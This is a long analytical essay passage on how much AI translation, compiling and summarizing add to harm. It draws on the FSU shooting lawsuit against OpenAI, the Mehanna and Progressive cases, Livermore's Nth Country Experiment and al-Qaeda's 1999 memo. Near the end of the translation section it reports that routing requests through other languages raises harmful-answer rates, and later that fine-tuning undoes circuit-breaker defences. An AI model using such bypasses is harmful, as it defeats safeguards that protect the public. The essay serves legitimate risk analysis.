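Joshi could argue that even if the timing did not make an attack more likely, an attack at another hour might have missed her husband, whose death she is suing over. PBS reports that the shooting took place just before lunch on a weekday, which fits ChatGPT's answer. It also fits what any student would have known, so she would still have to show that the answer influenced the choice of time.

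Her other argument is that he was not already determined. She alleges that ChatGPT flattered him, fed his delusions and emboldened him over several months. The availability argument doesn't address this, because encouragement isn't a fact he could have looked up. OpenAI denies that it happened. The details in the complaint support both sides. ChatGPT praised him and stayed friendly through talk of extremism and past shootings, but it also advised him to see a therapist. When he asked numerous questions about suicide, she says, it gave the standard hotline message only twice. CyberScoop quotes her claim of a "direct causal connection" between OpenAI's failures and the harm. Encouragement seems to me the more promising basis for that claim, though it is also harder to prove.

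The last question is whether OpenAI should have acted on signs of intent. Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have alarmed "any thinking human". By her account, Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and had been bullied, discussed school shootings with it, and sent it pictures of guns. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU, and then what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT also recalled something he said in an earlier chat, which she takes as evidence that it could have connected these conversations.

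However, she is choosing from hundreds of chats, many of them about homework, exercise and dating, and she already knows the outcome. Plenty of harmless people ask about past shootings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 100 million users are planning an attack, and that some pattern of questions appears in the chats of nine of them and of one in every 10,000 other users. A search for the pattern would find nine planners and about 10,000 harmless people. At ten minutes each, one employee could review them all in about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year's work. But reporting them all to the police could send officers to the homes of 10,000 harmless people. A duty to look is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to warn, which is the duty OpenAI denies in its motion.

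None of this depends on whether the answers were public. If ChatGPT had refused every question about guns, it would have added no capability, but the same signs would still have been in the logs. OpenAI's rules of October 2025, six months after the shooting, treat intent as a separate consideration, as in the example of the spherical bomb. The policies that Florida has subpoenaed should show what OpenAI's staff were supposed to do when a user seemed dangerous.

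## The Mehanna prosecution and what translation adds

Tarek Mehanna, an American from Sudbury, Massachusetts, translated Arabic texts and videos supporting al-Qaeda into English and posted them on a website. At least some of this material was already public in Arabic, but language was the main obstacle for the people who read his translations. Language wasn't an issue in the Florida case, because Phoenix Ikner wrote to ChatGPT in English and got his answers in English. Federal prosecutors argued that Mehanna's translation was a crime, and a jury convicted him, but the appeals court based its decision to uphold the verdict on a trip he had taken to Yemen.

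### The trip and the translations

In February 2004, when he was 21, Mehanna flew to the Middle East with two friends. One soon went home. According to prosecutors, Mehanna and the other friend spent a week in Yemen looking for a terrorist training camp so they could fight American soldiers in Iraq. They didn't find one. Mehanna said he had gone there to study.

The following year he began translating for At-Tibyan, a website for people sympathetic to al-Qaeda. American law forbids giving "material support", which can include services, to a group the government has designated as a terrorist organization. The prosecution's second theory was that the translations were a service to al-Qaeda.

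*Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Carlin and Palmer) gives the government's account of how this worked. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq asked At-Tibyan to translate its online magazine and other material. In 2005 a site administrator sent Mehanna a video of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri and explained that al-Qaeda had asked for a translation. Mehanna also received an unreleased video, with instructions not to show it to anyone until At-Tibyan released it. The availability argument doesn't apply to that video, because the public could not get it in any language when he translated it.

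Mehanna's defence relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *United States v. Mehanna (Amicus)*, a summary by the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal group that supported him, describes the translations very differently, as a religious text and the subtitles of a publicly available video. It adds that he neither made them at a terrorist group's request nor gave them to one. Prosecutors called one book in the case a "training manual", although its advice included learning to swim and getting fit.

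After a trial of about 37 days, the jury convicted Mehanna on all seven counts, four related to terrorism and three for lying to investigators. In April 2012 the judge sentenced him to seventeen and a half years in prison. *Applying the Holder Standard to Speech That Provides Material Support to Terrorism* (2013) describes the controversy that followed in the national press, where his supporters said the government was persecuting him for his speech.

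### What the First Circuit decided

The First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, upheld every conviction in November 2013. The jury had returned a general verdict, so it did not say whether it relied on the trip, the translations or both. Mehanna argued that the convictions could not stand because the jurors might have punished him for protected speech.

In *United States v. Mehanna*, Selya (2013), writing for the court, answered with a rule from an earlier Supreme Court case. If a judge misstates the law, so that jurors may convict someone for conduct that isn't a crime, an appeals court may have to reverse. But if the judge states the law correctly and one of two theories of guilt lacks evidence, the verdict stands as long as the evidence supports the other. Selya found that the trial judge had stated the law correctly and that the evidence about Yemen was enough for all four terrorism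 counts. The court therefore had "no occasion to examine" whether the evidence about the translations would have been enough.

So the ruling does not decide whether Mehanna's translations were a crime or protected speech. His prison sentence does not settle the question either. One of the terrorism counts, conspiracy to kill people abroad, rested on the Yemen trip alone and carried the full 210 months. The three material-support counts, for which the translations were an alternative basis, carried 180 months each, to run at the same time. The translations therefore did not formally add to his time in prison, though a judge who had heard only about Yemen might have chosen a shorter term.

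Just Security's *Avoidance of the First Amendment Questions in the Mehanna Case* complained that a widely watched test case had left those questions unanswered. Margulies (2013), in *The First Circuit and the First Amendment*, thought the ruling offered more guidance than such critics allowed, and on at least one point it did. The defence had wanted the jury to look for a direct connection between Mehanna and al-Qaeda, but Selya wrote that the law requires no direct link. Someone who works through a go-between, as Mehanna allegedly did through At-Tibyan, can therefore still be guilty.

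### A new audience or old speech

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that speech counts as material support only if the speaker coordinates with a group he knows is a terrorist organization. The trial judge told Mehanna's jurors that independent advocacy is legal even when it advances such a group's goals. David Cole and Andrew March, two critics whom Just Security mentions, argued that the evidence of coordination fell far short of what the law requires.

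Coordination has little to do with uplift. Suppose a historian and an al-Qaeda volunteer translate the same video equally well and post it in the same place. They help the same English speakers to the same extent, but only the volunteer has committed a crime. If al-Qaeda asks the volunteer to translate a speech that nobody watches, he provides no uplift but is still guilty. Even a clear ruling on Mehanna's translations would therefore not have shown how much uplift they provided.

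One argument that Mehanna's translations added a lot is that an Arabic text is useless to someone who reads only English, so a translator creates an audience. The government said Mehanna hoped his work would bring al-Qaeda recruits. The opposing argument is that al-Qaeda had already published the speech, and that scholars and journalists regularly translate the same kind of text. A group of scholars, publishers and translators who work on Islam and the Middle East filed a brief in the appeal.

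The first side seems right about the audience. Suppose 500 of a website's 10,000 English-speaking visitors also read Arabic. A translation then multiplies the possible readership by 20, but only if it is the first. Once a newspaper has published a good English version, a volunteer's version adds very little for anyone who can find the newspaper's. Scholarly translations therefore help the defence only where they came first and reached the same people. A historian might quote three paragraphs with a commentary in a journal that few people read, while At-Tibyan published whole works in al-Qaeda's style for readers who already sympathized.

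Propaganda also differs from a pump manual in that it mostly affects whether a person wants to do harm. A reader it persuades therefore has no "select" or "correct" stage to get through, and the translator may have supplied nearly everything the text can give. But most readers of a speech do nothing, and it is very hard to tell which of the others would have acted anyway.

The coordination test would be awkward to apply to an AI system. If a member of al-Qaeda's media team has a chatbot translate a speech, the chatbot does just what the group wants, but usually nobody at the company that runs it knows who is asking.

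### What a language model can do that older programs could not

In 2005 an English speaker with an Arabic video needed somebody like Mehanna to translate it. Free translation programs have since become much better, and one of them might be good enough for the farmer's German manual. But older programs translate more or less sentence by sentence, so they can get technical terms wrong. The German word *Dichtung*, for example, can mean either "seal" or "poetry". A language model given the whole manual will almost always choose "seal".

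Scanned pages are also difficult for older translation programs, which need text. Another program must first recognize the letters and digits on the page, and if it misreads a 3 as an 8, the translation will contain an 8. A language model that accepts images can read the page directly and detect that the 8 doesn't fit the rest of the table. It can also handle inconsistent notation. German writers separate thousands with a full stop where English writers use a comma, so "1.500" in a German manual usually means fifteen hundred, but a manual partly revised for export may use both systems.

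The farmer can also ask the model which bolt to loosen first, and it can answer from the German manual without translating the other 80 pages. If she has no manual, a model with a search tool can turn her English question into German search terms and find one she didn't know existed. A model that seems to help only with the "read" stage can therefore also help with finding, selecting and correcting.

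How well this works depends on the language. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy had GPT-5.4 translate English web pages into other languages, including Igbo and Swahili, which have relatively little text online. Two other models checked whether the translations kept the details a reader would need to act on them, and each passed at least 97.3% of the pages. That is impressive, but both judges were AI systems, the pages were not crooked scans, and the farmer needs a translation into English.

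The same researchers tested models in the direction she needs, giving them short requests in various languages and asking for a summary of the goal in English. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, correctly summarized 99.2% of the English requests. For Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, their success rates ranged from 10.0% to 48.4%. Larger models scored between 60.1% and 94.7%. A model that can't summarize a short request in Lao is unlikely to do better with a technical manual.

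### Extremist groups and AI translation

The most detailed public example is a single video, described in Bolpagni (2025), *AI-powered Translation*. An Islamic State supporter posted it in May 2025 on a chat server with more than 10,800 users. The original was an Arabic reading of an editorial from the group's weekly newspaper. The producer used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to turn the audio into English text and added the text as subtitles. Another supporter praised the quality of the translation the same day.

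Bolpagni expects tools like this to bring the group more readers. He may be right, but one video and one compliment are too little evidence to tell. He also observes that platforms are less likely to remove Islamic State propaganda in Arabic than in English, so a translation that more people could understand might also be removed sooner.

In a report attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), the UN experts who monitor al-Qaeda and Islamic State wrote that terrorist groups had used AI-enhanced translation to reach audiences quickly in several languages. They gave no figures for how many people read the translations or what those people did next. They said the groups' overall use of AI, mostly in propaganda, was growing more skilful but was not "a step change in capability". Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation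 and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists several ways in which terrorists abuse AI, including making deepfakes, running chatbots and researching attacks, but does not list translation.

Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, is more sceptical. He accepts that supporters have used AI to translate material from Islamic State's newspaper, but finds little evidence of a surge in extremist material, better targeting of new groups, or more effective propaganda. Most of the activity he describes is experimentation by supporters, and some prominent experiments have not become routine.

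One reason may be that these groups already have translators. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026) found two TikTok accounts that claimed to belong to "The Knights of Translation", an outlet that puts Islamic State content into several languages. Both posted in Kurdish, and they had more than 3,000 and 800 followers. A group with bilingual volunteers gains mainly speed from AI, though it may gain much more in a language that none of its volunteers speak. Some propaganda hardly needs translating. On Facebook, Ayad found the highest engagement with unaltered Islamic State videos among Bengali-language accounts, one of which drew 359,000 views in a month with eight clips.

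All this evidence is about propaganda. We can learn very little from it about someone who wants to read a hazardous technical document written in a foreign language, and that person would have no reason to post the translation where researchers could find it.

### Translation that nobody asked for

A person can also get a translation without requesting one. In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues sent ten models requests for harmful help, each with the address of a relevant web page. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then answer or refuse. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately.

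When the request was in English and only the page was in another language, the models answered in English 82.7% to 98.0% of the time, depending on their size and type. OpenAI's permission to translate text that a user pastes in does not extend to fetching the text from a link. But a model that fetches a foreign-language page anyway will probably translate whatever it uses.

Changing only the language of the page did not make the answers consistently more harmful. Among requests where the model opened the page, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points in four small models and 3.1 points in four closed models, which people can use only through the companies that run them. These results give little sign that foreign pages slip past a model's safety training, but they also suggest that a foreign language does little to keep people from using a dangerous page. An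 English speaker who supplied a page in Swahili got harmful answers almost as often as one who supplied it in English. However, some of those answers may have come from the model's own knowledge, and the researchers scored the answers for harmfulness, not accuracy.

When the researchers told the four closed models to answer in the language of the page, 57.4% of answers were harmful, compared with 50.3% when the models had to answer in English. Nearly all of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where it averaged 12.3 percentage points. For Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

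These percentages are rough. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and native speakers who rated samples in English, Chinese and Hindi agreed with it between 78% and 85% of the time. No native speakers checked the labels for Igbo or Swahili. Of the 296 requests, 80 concerned copyrighted text, where the harm is the copying and nobody becomes more dangerous. The four closed models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers did not compare the models with a free translation program.

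### When a free program is enough

Anyone defending an AI system's translation can reply that free programs removed the language barrier years ago. For a short text in a common language, this is nearly always right. For example, the producer of the Islamic State subtitles could run Whisper, which is free and open-source, without any company's permission. A chatbot that refused to translate the same editorial would have prevented nothing.

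The reply gets weaker as texts get longer, because errors accumulate. Suppose a reader needs every important term in a document to be translated correctly. To use invented numbers, say a free program gets each term right with a probability of 0.99 in a common language and 0.8 in a rare one, while a language model does so with a probability of 0.999 and 0.95. If a short text has five important terms and a long manual has 200, the chances of a fully correct translation are as follows.

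| Text | Free program | Language model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, common language | 95% | 99.5% | 4 |
| Long, common language | 13% | 82% | 68 |
| Short, rare language | 33% | 77% | 45 |
| Long, rare language | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A difference that is barely visible in a five-term text determines whether the long manual is usable. Neither tool works in the last row, so the uplift is greatest for texts that are too hard for the free program but not for the language model. As models improve, more documents will fall into that range, until the free programs can handle them too.

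The table exaggerates the free program's trouble with long texts. A program that mistranslates a term will often do so on every page, so 200 terms don't give it 200 independent chances to fail. A reader may also notice some errors, such as a reference to poetry in a pump manual. She may need only two pages, but a bad translation makes it hard to tell which two.

It is also getting harder to say what counts as a free program, because companies now offer free chatbots and anyone with a decent computer can download a language model. If we include those in the baseline, one company's refusal makes even less difference in German or Arabic. It may still matter in Lao or Igbo, since the small models that run on an ordinary laptop did so badly at understanding short requests.

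Free translation programs can even increase what an AI system adds. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the four closed models opened the page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of requests in English. For the same requests in six other languages, the rates ranged from 28.2% to 55.3%. Someone who speaks only English can use a free program to translate a request into one of those languages and the reply back into English.

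## The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article and what compiling public sources adds

Unlike Mehanna's readers, who had trouble with the "read" stage, the freelance journalist Howard Morland could read everything he wanted, but it was scattered across encyclopedias, technical reports and the memories of people who worked in weapons plants. In 1979 he compiled an account of how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, and the US government sued to stop the magazine from printing it. The government's lawyers argued that individually public facts can become secret when someone puts them together.

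### Six months of asking around

Morland had no security clearance, and his only scientific training was five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, taken while earning an economics degree. He spent about six months reading, touring weapons facilities with the Department of Energy's permission, and interviewing employees, usually after telling them what he was working on. He and his editors thought that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate about nuclear weapons. At the end of February 1979, the managing editor sent the finished article to the department and asked it to check the technical details.

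The department answered that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. On March 26 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction blocking publication until a full trial. Warren (1979) acknowledged in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* that he knew of no American court that had ever restrained a publication in this way.

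The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could work it out from an encyclopedia article.

The government gave two answers. First, it said that some of the article had never been public. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that its main ideas were not in the open literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Second, it argued that explaining certain ideas together for the first time was dangerous even if each fact was already public. Morland had managed to do this, but that did not mean everybody could.

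Warren accepted both of the government's answers but relied mainly on the first. He found that the article contained vital concepts that he could not find in any public source. Someone who thinks that a synthesis of purely public facts can never be secret could therefore still agree with the injunction. This makes the case weaker support for the government's second answer than it appears.

On the second answer, Warren pointed to the skill that compiling takes. Morland had to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and fill gaps in the sources with correct guesses. Warren compared him to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Very few of the magazine's other readers could have done that calculation from the same photograph.

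Warren thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and many good scientists. The public record suggested several possible designs without showing which was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has five equally likely designs and needs two years to try each. On average, it will reach the right one on the third attempt, after six years. If somebody tells it which one to try, it needs only two years, so it saves four years even though every design was already in print.

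The evidence was mixed on how hard the compiling was. George Rathjens, an MIT professor, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. But Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected facts about nuclear weapons as a hobby, worked out a design without seeing Morland's article, though it was not as good. Warren added that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. That is weak evidence that the compiling was hard, since by his own account most countries lacked the industry to build a bomb however much they knew.

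He also considered that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. Anthropic takes a similar view that a severe enough harm can outweigh the fact that information is freely available.

The lawsuit itself may also have revealed information. Scientists at a government laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government's own court papers had in effect confirmed that Morland was substantially right, and nobody could have gotten that confirmation from public sources. Meanwhile, a researcher found a report with detailed design information on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which Hansen set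 out what he had deduced, and several other newspapers threatened to print it too, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The government then dropped the case. The appeal ended on October 1 with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a bare order of dismissal, and no higher court ever decided whether a synthesis of public facts can be secret. Morland's article came out in November.

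### The Nth Country Experiment

The government had already tested what clever people could do with public sources. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California had young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because people worried at the time that an unknown number of countries would follow the first four nuclear powers.

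According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the experiment, and Robert Selden joined in 1965, the year before Pipkorn left. All three had recent doctorates in physics. They could use any open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers. The managers expected the project to last a year, but it took about three. Because the physicists worked on it only part-time, this amounted to three person-years of work.

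The three physicists finished with a design that the laboratory considered credible, and the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could do the same. However, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, suggested that not every group of three physicists would have succeeded. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

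Dobson and Selden learned that they had succeeded only after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them that the explosion would have been roughly as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. To keep them from finding out earlier, the managers allowed only written messages between the physicists and their supervising committee, in case an expert's raised eyebrows gave something away. So the managers thought that even a facial expression from someone who knew the answer could be a substantial help to people who had read everything in the library.

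Nobody built the weapon, and the report assumed that a country would also need factories, workshops and several hundred employees. A typical estimate for the plant that makes the nuclear material was $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run it. A paper design also leaves out tacit knowledge. Frank said that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on the understanding behind them. For a hydrogen bomb, the kind Morland later wrote about, the physicists saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

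### When a collection of public facts is secret

The government has published the report on the experiment with most of it blacked out, including the bibliography, even though anybody could read the books and articles it lists. A list of the publications that three excellent physicists found useful in three years of searching would spare the next reader much of the search.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets a general rule for government secrets based on similar reasoning. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that would itself qualify as secret and that the separate items do not reveal. An earlier order had the same clause, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the head of the US Navy told his classifiers to pay more attention to it.

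The rule covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot's summary of newspaper articles. The government used a broader law against Morland, the Atomic Energy Act. It defines secrets as "all data" on the design of atomic weapons that the government hasn't declassified, with no mention of who produced the data.

The usual reason for the rule is that foreign intelligence services assemble small pieces of information. In one case, a newspaper reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the US Army's major combat units. An Army regulation described the rating of any single unit as unclassified, but the whole list would show how ready the Army was to fight. The trial judge ordered the Army to release the list, reasoning that different people could each ask for one unit's rating. An appeals court reversed that order in 1982.

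*Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared as an article in 1992, argues in detail against such secrecy. If the pieces are public, it says, an adversary can collect them too, so the government takes on the burden of secrecy without keeping the information secret. If a collection does reveal a secret, at least one of the pieces should have been secret already. The Army seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because after refusing the reporter it made the rating of each single unit confidential. The rule also leaves it unclear how large a compilation must be to count as secret. For example, if the location of one missile silo is public but a list of all 500 is secret, the rule doesn't settle whether a list of 499 is secret.

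The author accepts that some compilations contain more information than their parts. A clerk can put an address list into alphabetical order without understanding it, but a technical handbook or review article requires an expert to decide which sources to trust and which to leave out. That judgement is new information, and the government may classify it if it is dangerous enough. Hard work alone doesn't make a compilation new information, so a list that took a clerk five years would still be public.

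One of the author's arguments assumes that damage adds up item by item. Releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them together does none either. But half a repair manual may be useless by itself, while both halves together let someone fix the machine. The farmer's chances earlier behaved in much the same way, with gains at different stages multiplying. The author would probably reply that one half should have been secret from the start. That is good advice for a government that hasn't published yet, but it doesn't help much with books that have been in libraries for decades, where assembling the information is the only step that anybody can still refuse to help with.

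### From 600 pages to two

Suppose a landlord's dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle. She has the owner's manual, the service manual, a parts catalogue and a stack of service bulletins, 600 pages in all, in a language she reads fluently. She asks an AI system for a two-page repair plan.

A good plan does more than shorten her reading. The service manual lists the pump as the cause, but a later bulletin lists a door switch for machines of her age, so writing the plan means choosing between them. The instructions for opening the base and for replacing the switch are in different documents, and the plan puts them in order. It also includes a warning that she will need a new seal once the base has been opened, and that none of the four documents gives the part number. Without that warning, she would probably have found out only after taking the machine apart.

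Here are some invented times, in minutes.

| Task | She reads everything | She uses the indexes and a search function | She uses the AI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading what applies | 1,200 | 150 | 5 |
| Settling contradictions | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Putting the steps in order | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Noticing what is missing | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Checking the plan against the manuals | 0 | 0 | 40 |
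| Repairing the dishwasher | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,420 | 370 | 150 |

The plan saves about 21 hours compared with reading everything, but less than four compared with a sensible search. The second figure is the fairer one because most people would search.

Saving time counts as uplift only if more people succeed as a result. A landlord who would have finished the job anyway gains only an afternoon, but many people give up. Suppose that, of 100 landlords, 30 would put up with the 280 minutes of paperwork that the search route takes, 80 would put up with the one hour that the plan takes, and half of those who get as far as the repair succeed. The plan then raises the number of working dishwashers from 15 to 40, an uplift of 25 percentage points, even though every fact in it was already in the manuals.

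The same compilation can have quite different effects on a government and on someone working alone. A government with a weapons programme is unlikely to give up because the reading is tedious, so the compilation mainly saves it time, which is what worried Warren. Someone working alone is more likely to quit over the reading, so a summary could change whether he tries at all. He is also more likely to fail later, at the practical work.

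### AI systems that search and compile

Many chatbots can now search the web, read what they find and write a report. Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, which describes its abilities and risks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collected three warnings from that year's cards. Google DeepMind expected that a revised Gemini 2.5 Pro might, within months, reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

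Each of the three warnings describes something a company could not rule out or expected soon, and each concerns a model's abilities as a whole. A model that recites facts from memory could therefore prompt the same warning as one that compiles them from 50 web pages. To measure what compiling adds, researchers would have to give people the same model with and without its search tool, or compare it with an ordinary search engine in a controlled trial.

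*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) summarizes more recent evidence from transcripts of tests that biosecurity scientists described to the *New York Times*. In these tests, leading chatbots gave detailed suggestions about dangerous pathogens. One reply was thousands of words long and resembled a laboratory protocol, although experts found technical errors in it. The developers responded that many of the tests used older models and that the answers would not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Other experts cautioned that chatbots alone do not make biological weapons easy to produce.

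Alexe is more worried that chatbots can join scattered public facts into a sequence and check whether a plan is feasible. In a small test, she posed as a crime writer and asked a chatbot about a virus. The answers broadly agreed with the published literature. They weren't complete instructions, but she thought they were accurate enough to be meaningful to somebody with training and a laboratory. That may be true, but such people can read the literature themselves, so they are a strange group to worry about in this case.

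She also describes a real case from November 2025, when police in the Indian state of Gujarat broke up an alleged plot to poison people with a toxin. The main suspect, a doctor, had researched chemicals and suppliers with ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot. Investigators concluded that he had not yet isolated the toxin. We can't tell from this account what the chatbot gave him that the search engines did not.

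### A model that had never read the dangerous papers

Developers who worry that a model knows too much can keep dangerous subjects out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology, training several models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list typical of research with possible uses in weapons. The strictest version of this filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents.

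They then gave the models a multiple-choice exam on background knowledge related to biological threats. The questions are harmless and stand in for more dangerous ones. The filtered models did little better than guessing, though their general abilities barely declined. They still scored below the unfiltered model even after further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant papers.

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of its own work, describes a second exam that is more relevant to summaries. The researchers collected abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers, on the forbidden subjects and had Claude write multiple-choice questions about them. They tested each model with and without the abstract. The filtered model again did about as well as chance without the abstract, but with it did almost as well as the model trained on everything.

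Asking a model to summarize a hazardous paper is like giving it an open-book exam, because the paper supplies the knowledge that the filter removed. The filtered model had hardly any relevant facts of its own to add, so the availability argument's third premise, that a transformation puts nothing new into the world, was about as true here as it can be. But the model could still find the right answer in a technical text, which is what a reader who lacks the time or the vocabulary needs. So a company can't conclude that a model's summaries are safe just because the model lacks knowledge of the subject.

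The exam was much easier than compiling, though. The answer was in a single-paragraph abstract, and no other source contradicted it. EleutherAI compares this to a search tool that always finds the right page. The filtered model also scored slightly lower than the unfiltered one, perhaps because the best answers combine the abstract with what the model learned in training. I expect that gap to widen when the task is to choose among 50 papers that disagree, but the researchers did not test this.

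They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its processing breaks down when a forbidden subject comes up. It worked much better on the open-book exam. But anyone who downloads such a model can easily undo this with a little more training, and none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. EleutherAI suggests that a company that keeps its model on its own computers could store the dangerous literature in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts, though this wouldn't stop users who bring their own documents.

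### Ordinary scholarship and lost details

Many scientists would object that compiling is what scholars do. Warren said Morland recognized what was relevant and put it together, which would also describe the writer of any good textbook. The Federation of American Scientists urged *The Progressive* to consider the damage its article could do, but also warned the court that later technologies, such as genetic engineering, would produce dangerous knowledge that the public still badly needed to discuss. A rule against summarizing biology papers would stop a lot of useful work to hinder very few people.

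I think that argument is right about the benefits of summaries, but it contradicts the claim that they add little. Scholars write review articles because they save readers months, and a summary that helps students that much would also be useful to a student who means harm. The case for helping has to be that there are very few such students, that they would fail at a later stage, or that the harm would be small.

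Another objection is that AI summaries leave out the details that matter. Suppose the landlord's repair depends on ten details, and each has a 95% chance of making it into the summary. The chance that all ten do is about 60%. Omissions are also hard to notice, because a two-page plan with a missing step looks as tidy as a complete one. If the landlord trusts a bad plan when she would otherwise have read the service manual carefully, her uplift may be negative.

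The strength of this objection depends on whether the reader can check the answer. The landlord has the manuals, can ask the system which page each step came from, and can run the dishwasher to find out within an hour or two whether she got it right. The Nth Country physicists were far better qualified, but they needed a weapons laboratory to tell them whether they had succeeded. Someone with a hazardous summary and no expert to ask may have to discover the missing detail through failed attempts, perhaps more than one. The objection will weaken as models improve and lose fewer details.

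## Al-Qaeda's 1999 memo and what pointing at a danger adds

Howard Morland and the Nth Country physicists knew from the start which weapon they were trying to understand. By contrast, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague in April 1999 that al-Qaeda had overlooked certain weapons until its enemies kept warning about them. If those warnings only repeated public information, they would count as harmless under the availability argument.

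### A second-hand computer in Kabul

The memo became public by accident. In 2001, Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, paid $1,100 for two used computers to replace a smashed laptop (ArtsJournal, 2004, retelling his later article in *The Atlantic*). Thieves had stolen both machines from al-Qaeda's Kabul headquarters on November 12, hours before the Taliban lost the city. One, an IBM desktop used mainly by al-Zawahiri, held hundreds of text documents and video files dating back to early 1997, according to *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001).

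Accounts of the theft vary a little. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna write that the seller said the computer came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. In Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a looter says he got the desktop after an American air raid. The *Journal* said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic, so the memo is probably genuine.

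Al-Zawahiri addressed the memo to Atef on April 15, 1999, after reading most of a book on the subject. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, his group had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by often voicing concern about how easy they were to make. Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, takes "them" to mean chemical as well as biological weapons.

Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the enemy in question may have been William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said, greatly exaggerating, that the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the population.

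### How much one memo can prove

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) states without qualification that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The memo doesn't fully support that claim. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be true, since the attack was probably one reason Americans were issuing so many warnings. But in that case al-Qaeda might have got the idea from the news even without Cohen.

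The group also had a committee for weapons of mass destruction, part of a structure it formalized in the early 1990s. The warnings may therefore have had the smaller effect of steering an existing ambition towards particular weapons, rather than creating that ambition.

Al-Zawahiri also had a reason to mention the enemy's fears. He seems to have wanted Atef's backing for a new project, and saying that it frightened the Americans was a good way to win support. Groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing are unlikely to have written memos about it. The memo is therefore decent evidence that a warning can draw an adversary's attention to something public, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

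The programme achieved little. It began in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Money was evidently tight. In another message on the computer, quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*, al-Zawahiri told a subordinate to explain a $756 phone bill. Al-Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and dismissed him in 2000. The next man in charge had only a bachelor's degree, and the American-led invasion in October 2001 forced him to abandon his laboratory. A US commission later concluded that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first estimated, but there is no public evidence that it ever produced a weapon.

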